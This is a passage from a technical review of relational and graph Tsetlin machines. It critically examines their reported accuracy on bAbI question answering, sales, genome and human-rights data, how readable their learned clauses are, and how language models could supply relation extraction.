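The paper has no family example, but its definitions suggest how the grandparent rule would look. Bob's node has the property "first person in the question" and Peter's has "second person in the question". Both nodes send their property to their neighbours, and a clause matches a node that receives the first property over a parent edge and the second over a child edge. Mary's node receives both, and Jane's receives only Bob's. The node being checked stands for $Z_3$, so four checks are enough for this family.

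The graph version loses some expressive power in exchange for this saving. It keeps relations but not variables in the full sense, because a clause cannot check whether two unnamed nodes on different paths are the same one. This limit also follows from the definitions, although Granmo and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose that each of six people trusts exactly one other, and that nothing else distinguishes them. They could form one circle of six or two circles of three. In both cases every node receives the same messages in every layer, so no clause can tell the two graphs apart. The relational machine can distinguish them with the clause trusts($Z_1$, $Z_2$) AND trusts($Z_2$, $Z_3$) AND trusts($Z_3$, $Z_1$).

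The hardest language test in the paper concerns instructions that refer back to earlier ones, such as "Undo that" or "Bring it back in last place". The machine had to determine which of five images was in a given position after a series of swaps, deletions and restorations. Granmo and colleagues compare its accuracy with figures that other researchers published in 2017:

| Method | 3 instructions | 5 instructions |
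|---|---|---|
| Graph Tsetlin Machine | 64.14% | 57.92% |
| REINFORCE | 68.5% | 37.3% |
| Randomized beam search | 65.8% | 37.1% |
| Maximum marginal likelihood | 62.6% | 32.2% |

The machine's lead of more than 20 points at five instructions is striking, especially since two older methods did better at three instructions. But the group used a modified version of the dataset and did not rerun the older systems. The group also describes the nodes as the states before and after each action. If the input included the intermediate states, the machine received information that a system working from the instructions alone would have to infer.

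A second experiment used Amazon sales data, with customers, products and product categories as connected nodes. The group expanded the data tenfold and added different amounts of noise. At 20% noise, the graph machine was 78.73% accurate, compared with 20.13% for a standard Tsetlin machine and 83.45% for a graph neural network. At 0.5% noise, the figures were 98.73%, 76.73% and 99.52%, respectively. If copies of the same record ended up in both the training and the test data, the scores of all three methods partly reflect memorization.

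Neither experiment isolates the effect of the messages. A test on virus genomes comes closer, because it compares the graph machine with and without them. The machine identified the right virus out of five in 59.81% of cases with one layer, which allows no messages, and in 95.14% with two layers, close to the 96.35% of a graph neural network. So the messages can improve accuracy greatly, at least when the order of the parts carries much of the information.

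The machine's capacity is also limited because it stores messages in strings of bits, where different messages can overlap. In a test with 500 different symbols, 2,000 clauses gave lower accuracy than 1,000, even with the longest strings. Granmo and colleagues suspect that overlapping messages were the cause.

### Software

The main libraries apparently don't include the relational machine, although software exists for the graph machine. *torchtsetlin*, a library for PyTorch, has weighted, regression, convolutional and graph machines, but no relational one. The feature list that Ecosyste.ms gives for TMU, the group's general library, doesn't include one either, although "relational-logic" is among its tags. The group also distributes the graph machine separately, as the PyPI package *Graph Tsetlin Machine*.

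A programmer could probably rebuild the relational machine from these parts. Granmo and colleagues designed the graph machine to behave like the convolutional one when its nodes have no edges. If each permutation of the free variables were a separate node, with the true atoms as its properties, the existing code would run the "at least one match" test. The programmer would still have to extract the relations from the text, replace the names and generate the permutations.

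## How accurate and how readable the learned rules were

Saha and colleagues tested their machine on only the first of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of short stories with questions. In this task, one of the easiest, a single sentence contains the answer. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, generated the stories by simulating people who move between places and handle objects. The vocabulary is about 150 words and the data contain no errors, so a human reader can answer every question correctly. Weston and colleagues designed each task to test a single skill and wanted researchers to evaluate the same model on all 20.

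### The story experiment

The experiment used 6,000 samples, each with at most three statements about which of five places people went to and a question about where one of them is. Before training, Saha and colleagues converted each statement into an atom such as MoveTo(S1, William, Office), where S1 marks the first sentence. They assumed that every statement describes a move, that every question asks for a location, and that a later move overrides an earlier one. The machine therefore received the relations and the sentence order as input and did not have to extract anything from English text.

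| Input | Accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with names | 94.83% | 94.80 |
| Relations with placeholders | 99.48% | 92.53 |

The F-score combines how often the machine is right when it gives a certain answer with how many of the cases with that answer it finds. Oddly, this score fell while accuracy rose, and the researchers do not explain why. If they averaged the F-score over the possible answers, mistakes on a rare answer could have lowered it. Such mistakes hardly change the accuracy, but a rare answer counts as much as a common one in the average. Nobody can check this without results for each answer.

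The article presents the rise in accuracy next to a comparison with the propositional machine, but both accuracy figures come from relational inputs. It reports no accuracy for a machine that works directly from the words, so the experiment measures the benefit of replacing names with variables but not the benefit of using relations.

It's also unclear which inputs produced the lower figure, 94.83%. In their preprint, Saha and colleagues give the same accuracies but print the features without sentence numbers. Without them, a story in which William goes to the office and then to the pantry has the same input as one in which he goes to the pantry first, although the answers differ. If the lower figure comes from such features, the missing order would explain some of the errors.

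Two other parts of the method have no published accuracy figures. For the permutations of variables, Saha and colleagues report only how much they reduce the number of clauses. They also generated data about parents and grandparents but give no results. The story task does not need a free variable, so the experiment does not show whether the machine can learn a rule that does, such as the grandparent rule.

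On the same 6,000 samples, the machine with placeholders nearly matched the best of four neural networks:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 99.6% |
| Relational Tsetlin machine with placeholders | 99.5% |
| BART | 98.5% |
| Memory network | 98.2% |
| Relational Tsetlin machine with names | 94.8% |
| BERT bi-encoder | 84.5% |

The BERT model was not trained on the task, so its low score is weak evidence about the method. Training took 218 seconds for the Tsetlin machine and 220 for the memory network. The neural networks are text models, and nothing in the article suggests that they received the extracted relations. If they worked from the sentences, they also had to learn that "went", "moved" and "walked" mean the same thing here, while the extraction had already grouped these verbs together for the Tsetlin machine.

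Mitra and Baral's *Addressing a Question Answering Challenge by Combining Statistical Methods* had already reported in 2016 that a system that learns logical rules scored 100% on this task, the first of 20, and averaged 99.68% on all 20. The system translates the sentences into logic with a parser and learns the rules by inductive logic programming. Mitra and Baral helped it by specifying by hand which conditions and conclusions a rule could contain. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Saha and colleagues' negative verdict on inductive logic programming for question answering, at least when the text is clean.

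Mitra and Baral also gave their system the general principle that a fact remains true until an event ends it. Time is a variable in their rules, so a rule about moving applies to any sentence in a story. The relational Tsetlin machine has separate inputs for S1, S2 and S3 and must learn about each position separately.

### How much the placeholders leave to learn

With placeholders, the input records only which statements share a person, which share a place, and whom the question is about, so there are very few possible inputs.

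In a story of three statements, all three can be about the same person, two can share a person (in three ways), or each can be about a different person. If the person in the question appears in the story, there is one possible question when all three statements share a person, two for each of the three ways that two statements can share one, and three when all the people differ, which gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10 combinations. The places can also match or differ in five ways, so there are 10 × 5 = 50 inputs. Counting the same way gives 6 inputs for two statements and 1 for a single statement, so the machine can encounter at most 57 different inputs.

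With names, four people (a typical number for bAbI) and five places allow 18,500 different inputs of three statements, so 6,000 samples cover less than a third of them. A machine that learns from names therefore often has to answer questions about combinations it has never seen. With placeholders, each of the 57 inputs occurs about 105 times on average in the 6,000 samples and has exactly one correct answer. A table with 57 entries would answer every question correctly, including the one about Rory, whose name never occurs in training.

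The gain of almost five points is therefore believable, but most of it comes from how the data was prepared. An accuracy of 99.48% on so few inputs does not show that the machine found a general rule, since memorizing the inputs would give an even higher accuracy.

The same count matters for the noise test, in which Saha and colleagues added errors to the training data:

| Errors in the training data | Accuracy with placeholders |
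|---|---|
| 0% | 99.48% |
| 1% | 98.79% |
| 2% | 98.24% |
| 5% | 97.02% |
| 10% | 95.08% |

The paper does not describe the errors. If they were wrong answers, a table that stored the most frequent answer for each input would stay close to 100% accurate, because about nine in ten copies of each input would still have the correct answer. The paper reports that the accuracy of three other classifiers dropped by 3–5% on average, but doesn't give the noise level. The relational machine's accuracy dropped 4.4 points at 10% noise, which is within that range. The test shows that the machine still works when the data contain errors, but not that it handles them unusually well.

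### Reading the clauses

The clauses themselves give better evidence of what the machine learned. In the story where William goes to the office, Susan to the garden and William to the pantry, William becomes Per1 and Susan Per2, while the three places become Loc1, Loc2 and Loc3. The atom Q(Per1) means that the question is about Per1. Saha and colleagues list the clauses that are true for this story:

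| Answer | Clause in favour | Votes | Clause against | Votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loc1 | Q(Per1), MoveTo(S1, Per1, Loc1) | 3 | Q(Per1), MoveTo(S1, Per1, Loc1), MoveTo(S3, Per1, Loc3) | 47 | −44 |
| Loc2 | MoveTo(S1, Per1, Loc1) | 2 | Q(Per1), MoveTo(S3, Per1, Loc3) | 90 | −88 |
| Loc3 | Q(Per1), MoveTo(S1, Per1, Loc1), MoveTo(S3, Per1, Loc3) | 51 | none | 0 | +51 |

The machine correctly chooses Loc3, and the winning clause is easy to read: if the question is about Per1, who went to Loc1 in the first sentence and to Loc3 in the third, the answer is Loc3. But the first move is irrelevant, because William would be in the pantry wherever he had gone before.

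The effect of this extra condition depends on how people are numbered, which the article describes in two ways. If the first person in the story becomes Per1, then MoveTo(S1, Per1, Loc1) is true for every story, so the condition adds nothing. If the person in the question becomes Per1, the condition excludes stories in which that person appears only later, for example when Susan makes the first two moves and William the third. The clause then covers only two of the five inputs whose answer is Loc3, but would cover all five without the extra condition. The machine did learn the shorter combination that omits this condition, but it uses it to vote against Loc2.

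Some clauses make little sense alone. For example, two votes go to Loc2 because Per1 went to Loc1. In the version with names, 12 votes go to the garden because Susan went there, although the clause does not check whether the question is about Susan. Other clauses outvote these, so the answer is still right. Because a single clause can mislead, someone who wants to know why the machine gave an answer has to look at the balance of votes.

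The researchers allowed no negated literals in these experiments. This keeps the clauses short but prevents them from expressing that William went to the office and has not moved since. Negated literals can express this, but they make the clauses much longer. The example in the article, a clause that votes for the office, has 11 conditions, nine of them negated. Five of the negated conditions concern places where Susan did not go in the third sentence. The clause also requires that William did not go to the garden, the foyer or the kitchen in that sentence, but it leaves out the pantry, where he went, so it is true for this story and votes for the wrong answer.

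Saha and colleagues illustrate the gain in readability with three versions of the winning clause. The version based on words has ten conditions, including that the third sentence contains "walked" and does not contain "Garden". The relational version with names has three conditions, and the last version keeps those three but replaces the names with placeholders. Extracting the relations, which the researchers did before the machine started learning, made the clause shorter, and the placeholders made it apply to other people and places.

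"A Relational Tsetlin Machine with Applications to Natural Language Understanding" also claims that the relational machine produces a much smaller knowledge base, meaning the whole set of learned rules. According to the introduction, it is at least ten times smaller than the propositional machine's, but according to the conclusion, it is up to ten times smaller. The paper has no table of sizes to show which is right. A large reduction is plausible, but the ratio would depend on how many names the stories contain.

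### The printed logic program

At the end of the experiment, Saha and colleagues present the story as a program of Horn clauses, but the program does not match the story. It lists as a fact that Susan is currently in the pantry, although she went to the garden. It also lists as a fact that William is in the pantry, which is the answer it should derive.

Its only general rule is

MoveTo(P, L) ← Person(P), Location(L), not CurrentlyAt(P, L).

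Under this rule, a person moves to every place where they are not. Applied to the program's facts, the rule implies that William and Susan each went to both the office and the garden, but two of these four moves never happened. The rule also fails to produce William's move to the pantry, which answers the question, because he is already there.

The clauses that the machine learned are better than this program. They infer a location from moves, as the task requires, whereas the program infers moves from locations. A correct translation of the useful part would be

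CurrentlyAt(P, L) ← Q(P), MoveTo(S3, P, L).

This rule covers only stories whose third sentence is about the person in the question. The researchers also give a more general rule, that a person is at the place they last moved to, whichever sentence n describes the move. The general rule is correct, but the printed clauses mention only particular sentences, and the researchers generalized from the third sentence to sentence n themselves.

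### Human-rights reports

In 2023, Bhattarai and colleagues applied the machine to sentences from real human-rights reports. The task was to decide whether a sentence describes a severe violation. They started from the output of PULSAR, a system that marks who does what to whom in such reports, and compared the relational machine with a standard Tsetlin machine and two neural networks:

| Method | Accuracy |
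|---|---|
| Relational Tsetlin machine, average of 10 runs | 94.71% |
| CNN | 74.77% |
| LSTM | 73.9% |
| Standard Tsetlin machine, average of 10 runs | 68.22% |

The relational machine led neural networks by 20 points, but its input included something close to the answer. For each sentence, the researchers counted positive and negative words and assigned the relation "support" if more were positive or "suppress" if more were negative. They used this relation both as an input to the machine and to label the sentence as severe or non-severe. To do well, the machine only had to learn which relation went with which label. The paper does not make clear whether the other methods also received the relation. If they did not, they had to reconstruct the word count from the text, and the comparison is weak evidence about learning with variables.

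Counting words is also a poor way to find out who supports whom. In one sentence, a government defends a waiting period as necessary to determine whether a woman is still pregnant by her former husband. The method codes this as the government supporting both the woman and the child, and the label is "no violation". The learned clause, in which the subject supports both objects and suppresses neither, is easy to read. But the sentence reports a government's justification for a restriction, which is not support for the woman. A reader who sees only the clause cannot notice the mistake.

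Two other examples in the paper have the same problem. A law that lets the police make arrests without a warrant counts as support for the police. A sentence about disciplining police officers who violate human rights counts as suppression, with the government as "perpetrator" and the police as "victim". The study's labelling rule would therefore class the warrantless arrests as harmless and the discipline as a violation.

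Neither Saha and colleagues nor Bhattarai and colleagues tested readability on people, for example by asking them to predict the machine's answer from its clauses or to find a clause that is wrong. Both papers show selected clauses and leave the judgment to the reader. These clauses are easier to read than the weights of a neural network, but they may not help someone detect an error, and the waiting-period sentence suggests that they often won't if the error is in the extraction.

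### Can better extraction solve the problem?

Saha and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They chose toy examples because the relations are simple and well understood, which makes the method easier to explain, and they say that tests on longer, more realistic texts are in progress. They treat extraction as a separate component, which could be another Tsetlin machine, an existing database or some other method.

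The first reply is reasonable for a paper that introduces a method, though it doesn't support the broader remark that such learning could approach a human-level understanding of the world. The second has become stronger since 2021, because language models are good at turning sentences into relations. In *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to translate bAbI stories into logic, and a separate program, ILASP, to learn the rules. Together they scored 100% on 15 of the 20 tasks, including the first, without any hand-written task-specific rules. Learning took 40 seconds per task on average.

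Borroto and colleagues could not solve three tasks, including the second, which requires finding an object by working out who carried it where. The language model could translate the stories, but there were too many possible rules for ILASP. Learning rules that combine several facts therefore remains difficult even when extraction is good. Nobody has published a test of the relational Tsetlin machine on those tasks.

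People can also write the rules themselves. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) combined GPT-3 with hand-written rules and averaged 99.99% on bAbI, with only two answers that disagreed with the dataset. Borroto and colleagues cite experiments where language models alone did considerably worse, but these used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

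A language model can also supply a Tsetlin machine with knowledge about words. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (April 2026) uses GPT-4o to write example texts for each class. A Tsetlin machine without negated literals picks out their typical words, and the method then adds such words to real texts as extra inputs for a standard machine. On short film reviews, accuracy rose from 75.61% to 85.24%, compared with 94.00% for the language model BERT. On news articles, it rose from 88.34% to 93.10%, close to BERT's 94.75%.

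The machine is still propositional, and the evidence that it is readable again consists of examples. In one example, the standard machine classified a sentence about failed talks between two nations as world news. The method added words such as "deal", "proposal" and "conflict", and a clause requiring "proposal" and "conflict" then helped change the classification to business news. The paper presents this as a correction. The clause is short and clear, but the sentence contains neither word, and many readers would prefer the original classification.
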